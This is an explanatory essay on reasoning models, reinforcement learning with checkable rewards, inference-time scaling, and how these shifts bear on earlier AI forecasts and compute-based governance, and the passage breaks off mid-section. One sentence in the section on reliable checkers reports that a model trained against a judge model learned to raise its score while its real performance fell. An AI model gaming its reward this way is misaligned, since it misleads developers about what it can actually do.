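# Reasoning Models and Inference-Time Compute: How an Unexpected Shift Changed the Premises of AI Scenarios

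## How reasoning models work and what changed in 2024 and 2025

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of thought, often thousands of words, before answering. Developers produce this behaviour with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and a training algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. OpenAI announced the first such model, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described its training in detail.

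Before then, most people who wrote about the future of AI attributed progress mainly to the computation, or compute, used to train ever larger models on ever more text. Reasoning models added two more inputs, the compute used for RL and the compute a finished model uses each time it answers. Many published scenarios of AI development rest on the older picture, so the change affects how well their dates, costs and policy ideas still hold.

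### The stages of a model's life, and why scenarios depend on compute

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) divides the making and use of a model into pretraining, post-training and deployment. In pretraining, a network of adjustable numbers called parameters learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. After pretraining, a model can continue a text plausibly but is not yet a dependable assistant.

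Post-training covers everything developers do to the model after pretraining. Before reasoning models, it usually meant supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by reinforcement learning against a score that stood in for human preferences. Once deployed, the model answers users through inference, which means running the trained model to generate tokens one after another without changing its parameters.

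Scenario writers have to specify when an ability arrives, who has it and how much of it there is. They can't observe these things in advance, but they can measure chips, electricity and money, which for years grew steadily enough to extrapolate. Ord cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that pretraining compute for language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. A writer who believes that ability follows training compute can extend that trend to predict when an ability will arrive.

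The same belief about where compute goes affects a scenario's economics as well as its timeline, because it determines how many copies of a new model the scenario assumes. The chips that trained a model can later run it, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the number of simultaneous copies in the millions. If the model needs 100 times as much compute for each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once.

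### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give the fullest early account of how RL produces a reasoning model. They began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which they trained from the pretrained base by RL alone, with no human-written examples of reasoning. Each training step ran like this:

1. The system drew 32 questions from subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.
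2. For each question the current model wrote 16 separate attempts, with the working first and the final answer after it. Some randomness in the choice of tokens made the attempts differ.
3. A program scored every attempt. It compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and there was a further reward for keeping to the format. Nothing in the score depended on how the model had reasoned.
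4. The algorithm compared each attempt with the others on the same question. It then changed the parameters so that the better attempts became more probable and the worse ones less so.

The last step compares the attempts by calculating an "advantage" for each one, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, its advantage rises to about +3.9, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the useful questions are those it gets right only some of the time. Two further terms in the algorithm keep any single update from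 changing the model too much.

This differs from the older use of RL in chatbots mainly in where the score comes from. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that human preferences are a subjective and imperfect target, while a machine can verify answers in mathematics and code.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps. It tested R1-Zero on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% at the start of RL to 77.9% at the end. When DeepSeek had it answer each problem 16 times and took the most common answer, it scored 86.7%. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but went through conventional post-training, scored 39.2%.

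The chains of thought grew longer as the scores rose, although nobody had told the model to write more. Words that signal second thoughts, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and common after step 8,000. Some of the lengthening depended on a decision by the researchers. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

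R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore added training on a small set of readable examples before RL, a round of supervised fine-tuning after it, and a final round of RL that also covered helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8% on the same 2024 AIME, so the extra stages added little in mathematics. It solved 75% of the 2025 contest, which is a cleaner test because text about the 2024 problems might have been in the pretraining data.

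RL of this kind builds on strong pretraining and does not replace it. Guo and colleagues credit the base model with a good deal of this reasoning ability. Its pretraining data contained large amounts of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. When the team tried the same method on smaller models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and the longer outputs tended to become repetitive.

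The method also needs a reliable checker. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness was hard to determine. For writing and general helpfulness, it had to use a second model as judge. It used that reward only in the last 400 steps because, with longer training, the model learned to score well with the judge while its real performance fell. Software engineering gained little at first because each test took so long to run. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, R1 scored 49.2% against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

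### One long chain or many attempts

Once a model can use extra reasoning steps, a developer or user can get better answers by using more compute at inference, in two ways. Sequential scaling extends a single line of reasoning, so that later steps can build on and correct earlier ones. Parallel scaling runs many independent attempts and then picks an answer. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, describes the usual ways of picking, which are a majority vote and "best-of-n", where a checker selects the best of n attempts.

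Voting helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong answer. According to slides for a Stanford course (2026), voting raised the score of Minerva, an earlier mathematical model from Google, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a standard test, but the gains stopped before 100 samples. On AIME, voting across 64 samples raised the score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, only from 9.3% to 13.4%, according to Guo and colleagues. They attribute the small gain to the independence of the samples, since a model that cannot backtrack repeats its errors and no attempt benefits from another. For R1, voting added to the gains from reasoning, raising its score from 79.8% to 86.7%.

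Studies that hold the token budget equal disagree about whether sequential or parallel reasoning is better. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared the two on five open models and three reasoning benchmarks, and chains that refined earlier attempts beat parallel voting in 95.6% of configurations. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. It lengthened a single chain by prompting the model to wait and think more, and accuracy could fall as the chain grew. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, parallel attempts did about 22% better. However, the models were small and had learned to reason by imitating R1, and forcing a chain past its natural end is cruder than asking for a revised solution. The results are probably better evidence about how to lengthen a chain than about whether length helps.

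Developers have a practical reason to combine sequential and parallel reasoning. In standard models, the computation needed to relate every token to every other grows with the square of the text's length. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at ByteDance, where they trained a 36-billion-parameter model on competition programming. When responses averaged about 100,000 tokens, one reinforcement learning step took roughly four hours on 256 processors, so they split the work into 16 parallel threads, each with up to 16 rounds of writing, checking and revising. The system used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem and beat OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, on 456 hard problems.

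### The o1 charts and the logarithm

Most readers first met these ideas in two charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1 on 12 September 2024. Both plot o1's accuracy on AIME, counting one attempt per problem, against compute. The left chart shows compute used for reinforcement learning during training, and the right chart shows compute used at test time, while the model worked on the problems. Accuracy rises fairly smoothly in both. OpenAI describes the left chart as reinforcement learning, though some commentary, including a post on The Algorithmic Bridge, mistook it for the familiar gains from pretraining. Because neither chart concerns pretraining, they suggested two new ways to improve performance.

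According to the announcement, GPT-4o solved 12% of the AIME problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% with 1,000 attempts ranked by a learned scoring function. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

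The compute axis in both charts is logarithmic, so equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor. A straight line therefore means that every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 10,000 tokens to 100,000 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but takes ten times as many additional tokens.

For parallel attempts, simple probability explains most of this pattern. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on one attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. If p is one half, ten attempts all fail about 0.1% of the time. If p is one in a thousand, ten attempts succeed about 1% of the time, and reaching even odds takes nearly 700. In general, the model has a good chance of solving a problem after around 1/p attempts. Suppose the values of p in a benchmark are spread evenly across orders of magnitude,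 with as many problems between one in 10 and one in 100 as between one in 100 and one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts then adds about the same number of solved problems, so the share solved rises in a straight line when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this reasoning on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all problems improved far more slowly because a small share of them were very hard. The negative logarithm of the average success rate followed a power law, a·k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts. The paper also proved that this happens when the number of very hard problems itself follows a power law. Accuracy plotted against the number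 of attempts on a logarithmic axis is then an S-shaped curve with a nearly straight middle. This all assumes that someone can recognise a correct attempt among the failures, which is realistic for code with tests but much less so for an essay.

There is no comparable standard derivation for a single long chain, and the evidence is mainly observational. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of average chain length during RL, but they describe this as a regularity of their own set-up, not a universal law. One plausible reason for the pattern is that a long chain contains several attempts and checks, so part of the arithmetic of repeated attempts also applies. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) concludes that inference still lacks a general scaling law like the one for pretraining, because methods, problem difficulty and feedback quality all change the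 scaling curve.

In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) tested 19 open models on five benchmarks and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of inference compute up to a point that depended on the task, then flattened. Nearly all the models used more compute on the problems they got wrong than on those they got right. Balachandran and colleagues likewise found that R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 2025 AIME for a similar score. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), extra inference helps most when a model is competent at a task but has not mastered it. A weak model mostly repeats its failures, while a strong one has little room to improve.

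### Inference at deployment and inference during training

The phrase "inference compute" covers two kinds of spending. Inference at deployment answers users' queries, and the developer pays for it with every use. Inference during training happens inside the lab, where a model generates attempts or data that the developer then uses to train a model. The developer pays for this once, and it benefits every later answer.

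DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 512 attempts (16 at each of 32 questions), for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. On a set of 2024 competition problems, the finished R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o wrote 711. If the training attempts had averaged the same length as R1's, an assumption made only for illustration, DeepSeek would have generated about 47 billion tokens during training. That total doesn't depend on how many people later use the model.

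Suppose users then send the finished model a million such problems a day. Deployment passes the training total of 47 billion tokens before the end of the sixth day and reaches 3.2 trillion within a year, nearly 70 times as many. A model that answered each problem in 711 tokens would need about a twelfth as many tokens in deployment. This calculation omits the work of updating the parameters during training, but it shows why a forecast depends on which kind of inference produces the gains. If they come from longer thinking at deployment, each use of an advanced model costs more, whereas if they come from inference during training, most of the cost comes before release, as it did with pretraining.

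In practice developers do both, and use the output of one in the other. DeepSeek had a partly trained R1 write several solutions to each problem in a large set, kept only the correct ones, and used about 600,000 of them as examples for the next stage of training. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have made training data for o3, o1's successor, by running o1 many times.

An earlier example from the game of Go shows how much this can achieve. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played against itself using a compute-intensive search through possible moves, trained its network to predict what the search would choose, and repeated the cycle. The final system had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search. The network alone reached 3,055, a professional's level. When Ord wrote in October 2025, it was unclear whether language models could improve in the same way.

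RL has also grown quickly relative to pretraining. On the assumption above, R1-Zero generated about 0.3% as many tokens in its attempts as its base model was pretrained on. By July 2025, according to reports that Ord cites, xAI had used roughly as much compute for RL as for pretraining to develop Grok 4.

### From o1 to R1

- 12 September 2024: OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview. It kept the raw chains of thought hidden and showed users a summary.
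- November 2024: News outlets reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than before.
- December 2024: DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. In the same month OpenAI presented o3, which set a record on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark with a very large amount of inference compute per task.
- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1 with downloadable weights, four months after o1-preview. Its 79.8% on AIME matched the 79.2% that OpenAI had reported for the December version of o1.
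- September 2025: *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account of R1's training. Other groups were by then applying the method to existing models and trying to extend it beyond mathematics and code, as one researcher told Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

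## What earlier scenarios assumed about training runs

Five sets of documents from 2020 to October 2024 are a fair sample of how forecasters and governments used the size of training runs to reason about the future of AI.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated when developers could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) built on Cotra's work to estimate how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of the world's cognitive work to automating all of it. Both wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Around the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, British officials gathered evidence in the UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) and described five possible futures in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios*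 (2024). Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) examined how large training runs could become by the end of the decade. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read scenario, extrapolated compute similarly. In October 2024, a month after o1 came out, Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described what very capable AI might do for health, the economy and government.

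Four premises run through these documents:

- The training-run premise: what AI can do follows from the compute used in the largest training run.
- The copies premise: once a run ends, the chips that trained the model can at once run a vast number of copies of it.
- The entry-cost premise: only developers who can pay for the next run reach the frontier.
- The visibility premise: large runs are conspicuous, so governments can count and regulate them.

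### Capability follows the training run

Cotra measured training runs in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. She defined "transformative" AI as AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, and asked how many FLOP it would take to train it with the methods of 2020 and when someone would be able to buy that many. In a visual guide to her framework, Epoch AI describes this as treating compute as a key bottleneck to progress.

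Her main estimates use a formula for the cost of training a large neural network:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model needs to run for one "subjective second", the equivalent of a second of human thought. H is the effective horizon, which is roughly how many subjective seconds of work it takes to determine whether a change made the model better or worse. K·P^α is the number of stretches of that length that training requires, and it rises with the number of parameters, P. Cotra centred F on 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, and P on about 3 × 10^14. She was least sure about H and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Since a year has about 30 million seconds, a one-year horizon requires 30 million times as much training compute as a one-second horizon. This is why her median estimates range from about 10^31 to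 10^38 FLOP.

The compute needed to run the model enters the formula only through F, and a higher F raises the compute needed for training. Cotra based F on human speed. She expected a model to need between 0.1 and 10 passes through its network per second, partly because people speak about 2.5 words a second and read about four. Under the formula, a smaller model cannot make up for its size by thinking longer about a hard problem.

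However, Cotra's idea of training included more than pretraining. She expected models that write code to improve through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on signals such as whether the code ran and passed its tests. DeepSeek did something close to this with R1 more than four years later. Her framework counts compute for reinforcement learning as part of the training run, so a shift of spending from pretraining to reinforcement learning fits her premise, but longer thinking at deployment does not.

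Davidson made the training-run premise more explicit. In announcing his draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he described a framework in which "AI capabilities increase continuously with more training compute" and with better algorithms. He combined the two into "effective compute", calculated as

effective compute = algorithm quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest run.

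If a new algorithm lets developers get the same result from a tenth of the FLOP, effective compute rises tenfold. Davidson's best guess was that a run of 10^32 effective FLOP would produce AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and that a run of 10^36 would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI able to perform essentially all of them. That put the gap at four orders of magnitude, but he thought it could be as small as one or as large as eight. In 10,000 simulations, with training requirements drawn from Cotra's distribution, the median time from 20% to full automation was about three years.

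The premise is hard to refute because almost any improvement in method can be counted as an increase in effective compute. A developer could record RL for reasoning as one more multiplier. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft doubted that this would work, arguing that chain-of-thought reasoning was a qualitative advance that measures of algorithmic efficiency could not capture, because it changes what the model does when it answers. The reviewer would not have been shocked if a new trick of this kind had led to AGI within a few years.

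The British papers treated the premise as less certain. UK Government officials, who consulted over 50 experts, noted that a decade of larger models and more compute had improved performance, and expected the next models to use about ten times as much training compute. But they reported that experts disagreed about what would come after. Some thought that more compute, data and money would be enough with existing designs, while others thought that scaling had limits and that progress would need new algorithms and better hardware. The officials listed four developments that could make the current approach falter: scarce compute, a plateau in the scaling laws, a shortage of good training data, and slow adoption. They also mentioned research on new training methods to improve planning and reasoning.

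Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI's 2024 report attributed a significant part of AI's improvement to this growth. The report examined limits from electricity, chip manufacturing, data, and the delays that restrict how fast a very large run can go. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. This comparison is informative only if one assumes that a jump in compute brings a comparable jump in ability. Epoch AI's later *AI in 2030* considers compute for both training and inference.

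Amodei defined "powerful AI" by what it could do, such as outperforming Nobel Prize winners across most relevant fields, and gave no FLOP figure. He thought it would probably resemble existing language models, but allowed that it might have a different architecture or be trained differently. Little of his argument therefore depends on assumptions about training runs.

### Davidson's term for thinking time

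Davidson's model contains a term for trading training compute against the compute used to run the model. He cited gains from best-of-n selection, including an OpenAI experiment in which choosing the best of 100 solutions improved performance on mathematics problems as much as making the model 30 times larger. He inferred that developers might reach AGI-level performance with a training run one-tenth the size otherwise needed if they gave the model 100 times as long to think.

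A footnote in the version hosted by Open Philanthropy works through a larger case. In it, AGI requires a training run of 10^36 FLOP, and a developer has managed only 10^34 but has enough chips to run 100 billion copies of the full AGI if it existed. By spending all that compute on longer thinking, the developer might get the output of one billion AGIs from the weaker model. Using 100 times as much compute per copy would thus replace a hundredfold increase in training. In the earlier example, a hundredfold increase in thinking replaced only a tenfold increase in training, so the estimate was rough.

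Davidson thought the trade could reduce the size of the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and possibly more. Including the trade shortened his best-guess timeline by about five years. He ranked the limit on the trade seventh among the parameters that matter most for takeoff speed.

The trade nearly had a smaller role in the analysis. It was switched off in the draft the reviewer saw. The reviewer rated this a severe problem, since the results were very sensitive to the setting and developers had strong reasons to make the trade in practice. The reviewer's own theoretical analysis limited the trade to about three orders of magnitude.

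Davidson's model, the most detailed compute-based model before o1, allowed thinking time to substitute for training. But Davidson expected developers to make this trade as they approached AGI, when they would have far more compute for running models than they needed and could use the surplus for longer thinking. OpenAI and DeepSeek began selling longer thinking in 2024 and 2025, when they were serving ordinary customers and had no such surplus.

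### The same chips can run a vast number of copies

Davidson calculated that if training an AGI takes 10^36 FLOP and running one takes 10^16 FLOP per second, then, with some further assumptions, the world could run about 10 trillion copies by the time the first was trained. His main measure of takeoff required enough copies to replace every human worker in the automated tasks. This requirement changed his results by less than a year, because the compute needed to run the copies was rarely the bottleneck.

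He also expected each copy to be cheap to run. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, he noted that an Nvidia A100 chip rented for about $1 an hour and performed about 10^14 FLOP per second. Ten such chips would match a standard estimate of the human brain's computing power, 10^15 FLOP per second, for $10 an hour. Because chip prices were falling, he expected AI to do any task more cheaply than a person as soon as it could do the task at all.

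Davidson allowed for two exceptions. The first was that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run and become cheaper later, in which case forecasters should track when automation becomes profitable rather than when it becomes possible. This exception, made in a footnote, describes the economics of a model that needs a great deal of thinking time. The second was that if AGI needed less than about 10^28 FLOP to train, there might be too few chips to run the copies that would speed up research.

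Amodei stated the premise about running many copies most plainly, and made it part of his definition of powerful AI. He wrote that the resources used in training "can be repurposed to run millions of instances of it", each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human, and called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His figure was far below Davidson's 10 trillion because he assumed much smaller clusters, of the size he expected by about 2027. He expected the time needed for physical experiments and construction to slow the copies down, but he did not discuss whether each copy might need much more compute to think well. The essay later argues that AI could compress decades of biological research into a few years, which depends on having many copies, so this premise matters more to the essay than any claim about pretraining.

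The other documents contain less on this subject. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to run one model, but used the figure to work out how much training would take. Epoch AI's 2024 report assumed that companies would use some of their chips to serve customers, leaving fewer for training. The Government Office for Science built its scenarios from five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. Running cost was not one of them, although access included constraints on the availability of AI systems.

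### Only those who can pay for the next run reach the frontier

The British papers are clearest on who can build frontier models. The Government Office for Science named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies with the resources to train the largest models, and expected a few large technology companies to dominate for the next few years. It thought smaller companies and open-source developers could disrupt that dominance only if barriers such as compute, data and funding fell or mattered less.

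Its scenarios explored what would happen if they did. The authors scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on several scales. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" has the highest score for both capability and access, because developers release highly capable open-source models. "AI 'Wild West'" combines moderate capability with the widest access, with many actors, including authoritarian states, running their own systems. The other three scenarios score 1 for access. The British authors thus treated the entry-cost premise as a reasonable description of 2023 and an open question for 2030.

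In the forecasts, the premise that few developers could carry out the largest training runs follows from the numbers. In Davidson's model, the largest run uses about 10% of the world's AI compute within a few years after investors and governments "wake up" to AI's potential, so at most ten developers could carry out such a run at the same time. He also noted that a fast takeoff would leave less time for advances to spread, and so probably fewer competitors. In Epoch AI's 2024 report, continued scaling depends on whether companies are willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Cotra forecast when someone could first afford the necessary training run, and that date hardly depends on who else could afford it.

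Amodei applied the premise to geopolitics. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain an advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and limiting rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This strategy works best if rivals can't reach the frontier without large numbers of advanced chips.

### Large runs are visible

The visibility premise appears more in policy papers than in forecasts. GovAI (2023), an AI governance research centre, and its co-signatories suggested that the British government require companies to report training runs above a certain size, and perhaps later to obtain a licence for them. They also proposed that anyone seeking large amounts of public computing power be required to show responsible use or accept outside review. Governments soon adopted training-compute thresholds of their own.

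The forecasts made such proposals seem practical. If a frontier model requires one enormous run that only a few companies can afford, in a data centre that needs as much power as a city, then regulators have few sites to watch. The forecasters didn't need to argue for this because it followed from how they described progress.

The UK Government's 2023 paper warned that people outside the companies would continue to find it hard to monitor what new models could do, because of secrecy about training data, limited evaluation tools and the pace of development. Regulators could use training compute, measured in FLOP, to estimate a model's abilities only if the two were closely related. Otherwise, a regulator could see every large training run and still miss a model that gained its abilities in some other way.

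The table gives the clearest wording for each premise, or the nearest equivalent where a document only implies it.

| Premise | Document | Wording or nearest equivalent | How firmly it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Cotra | "the amount of computation required to train a transformative model" | Explicit |
| Training run | Davidson | "the number of tasks you can automate is tied to the largest training run" | Explicit, but longer thinking can replace some training |
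| Training run | UK Government | "increasing model size and compute yielding improved capabilities" | Explicit for the past, disputed for the future |
| Training run | Epoch AI, 2024 | Compute growth accounts for a significant part of AI's improvement | Explicit |
| Training run | Amodei | Powerful AI "might be trained differently" | Unstated, with room for exceptions |
| Copies | Davidson | "runtime compute is rarely a bottleneck" | Explicit, with exceptions in footnotes |
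| Copies | Amodei | "can be repurposed to run millions of instances of it" | Explicit |
| Copies | Epoch AI, 2024 | Some chips serve customers and are unavailable for training | Unstated |
| Entry cost | Government Office for Science | "who have the resources to train the largest models" | Explicit, with exceptions in two of five scenarios |
| Entry cost | Epoch AI, 2024 | Scaling to 2030 requires hundreds of billions of dollars | Implied |
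| Entry cost | Amodei | Democracies can keep a lead by controlling the supply of chips | Implied |
| Visibility | GovAI | Companies should report "training runs above a certain" size | Explicit, as a policy proposal |
| Visibility | UK Government | Monitoring by outsiders "will continue to be difficult" | Doubtful about tracking abilities |

### Why the biological anchors forecast missed

Cotra's original forecast put the arrival of transformative AI around the 2050s, which now looks much too late. Her report predates reasoning models and does not account for longer thinking, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes most of the error to her estimate of how fast algorithms improve.

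The retrospective draws on a 2025 review of Davidson's model by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold, because physical compute for training grew 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency tripled. Their forecasts were close on spending and the price of compute, but they had expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by only about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%.

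Cotra had based her estimate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image classifiers. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system nobody has yet built. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research suggested instead that gains were much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones.

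If AGI was twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute away in 2020, roughly the distance assumed in the retrospective, reaching it would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and just under 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress, and keeping the forecasters' lower figure for physical compute, gives about 13 years, so algorithmic progress accounts for most of the difference. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's full model, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

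By comparison, a single new technique worth ten times as much training compute would bring the date forward by about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster. The retrospective therefore treats the arrival of "test-time compute" in 2024 as a real change in trend, visible in the length of tasks that models can complete, but probably not a major cause of Cotra's error. Even if reasoning counts as an algorithmic advance, the two explanations probably don't overlap much, because Epoch AI's data cover 2020 to 2025 and reasoning models appeared only towards the end of that period.

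The biological anchors report was therefore badly wrong about the date, but its central premise held up fairly well. Progress after 2020 came largely from bigger training runs and better use of them, so the failed forecast is not by itself evidence that reasoning models overturned the assumptions behind it. Correcting the date would not show that the other premises were right, either. The algorithmic progress Cotra had in mind makes a given ability cheaper to train, whereas longer thinking makes each use of it more expensive, so a forecast of 2030 could be right about the date and still wrong about how many copies anyone could then afford to run.

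## Four views of what the shift means

Some writers think that reasoning models invalidated the premises of the earlier scenarios. Others think that developers have only added a new ingredient to the same approach, that the gain was large but can't be repeated, or that it starts a loop of ever faster improvement. The same writer can argue for more than one of these views. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has argued for three of them at different points, because he thinks the consequences depend on how developers use the extra compute.

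### The old premises no longer hold

Ord (2025) set out this view in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that February, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1. He started from press reports that pretraining runs well beyond the size of GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, possibly because developers were running short of good text. He asked what would follow if base models stayed near GPT-4's level while developers scaled up inference at deployment.

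Earlier studies had suggested that ten times as much inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. Ord condensed this into a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

The formula makes the two kinds of compute look interchangeable. Ord argued that they aren't, because they affect the developer's bill differently. Leaving out constant factors, he approximated the compute a model uses over its lifetime as

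total compute ≈ N·D + post-training + d·N·I

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of answers the model gives and I the number of tokens per answer. For a model of GPT-4's class he used 10^12 parameters, 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Deployment then overtakes pretraining after 10 billion answers, and he understood that leading commercial models usually pass that point.

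A tenfold increase in pretraining compute normally means about three times as many parameters and three times as much data, so each answer costs about three times as much. The rule of thumb implies that getting the same gain from longer answers would take about 27 times as many tokens. A developer with many customers would therefore much prefer the larger pretraining run, if larger runs still worked.

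The shift weakens the copies premise most, because heavier inference means fewer copies can run on the same chips. Ord pointed out that one could also think of this as slower copies. A hundredfold slowdown would reduce Amodei's figure of 10 to 100 times human speed to 0.1 to 1 times human speed.

Ord had also expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than human workers, so their owners could deploy them at once and spend the profits on chips for more copies. But each tenfold increase in thinking could raise the cost of using these systems by up to tenfold. For a while they might cost more than the people they could replace, which would give safety researchers time to study them and political leaders time to see them demonstrated before they changed the economy.

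The entry-cost premise also weakens. Language models had resembled software, which is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to one more customer, and markets for such products tend to end up with a few large companies. A higher cost per answer reduces those companies' advantage and might leave room for smaller firms. Model weights also lose some of their value, because anyone who steals or downloads them still has to pay for inference.

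Governments would find it harder to track frontier models by watching the largest data centres, because inference doesn't have to happen in one enormous site. Training-compute thresholds, such as the 10^25 FLOP the EU's AI Act uses and the 10^26 a US executive order used, would also become less reliable. Ord suggested that a model trained with only 10^24 FLOP might, with 10,000 times as much inference, perform like one trained with 10^27. He acknowledged that many techniques stop helping long before that point, but OpenAI had already shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

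### What Ord changed by October 2025

GovAI published a revised version of the paper eight months later. Ord kept essentially the same argument about copies and running costs, but now assumed base models near the level of GPT-5. He softened or qualified several other claims.

| Subject | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Less valuable | "Somewhat" less valuable, with an exception for some kinds of misuse |
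| Open-weight models | Could become much less valuable to users, and less dangerous | "Somewhat" smaller benefits and risks, with the same exception |
| Training-compute thresholds | Inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" | Inference scaling complicates the approach, which may still be worth keeping |
| Chip export controls | Not discussed | Probably less effective, because more companies can supply inference |
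| A training loop for language models | Plausible, given the precedent in Go | Plausible, but the lack of a successful example "should give pause" |

The exception for misuse is substantive. High running costs deter a thief who wants to serve millions of customers, but they matter much less to someone who wants help with a few tasks, such as acquiring a biological weapon, and can pay for a lot of thinking on each. Inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough for that person. The February claim holds for commercial theft but may be backwards for some of the cases that worry security experts most.

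Ord added that models with large training runs also benefit from longer thinking, so the most capable models would probably still exceed the threshold. He dropped the formula with the factor of 0.7 and noted that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, but he kept the example of the model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

### The same scaling with a new ingredient

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a response to R1 published about a week after the model's release, makes the clearest case for treating reasoning models as the continuation of an old pattern. Amodei heads a competitor of DeepSeek and was defending American limits on chip sales to China.

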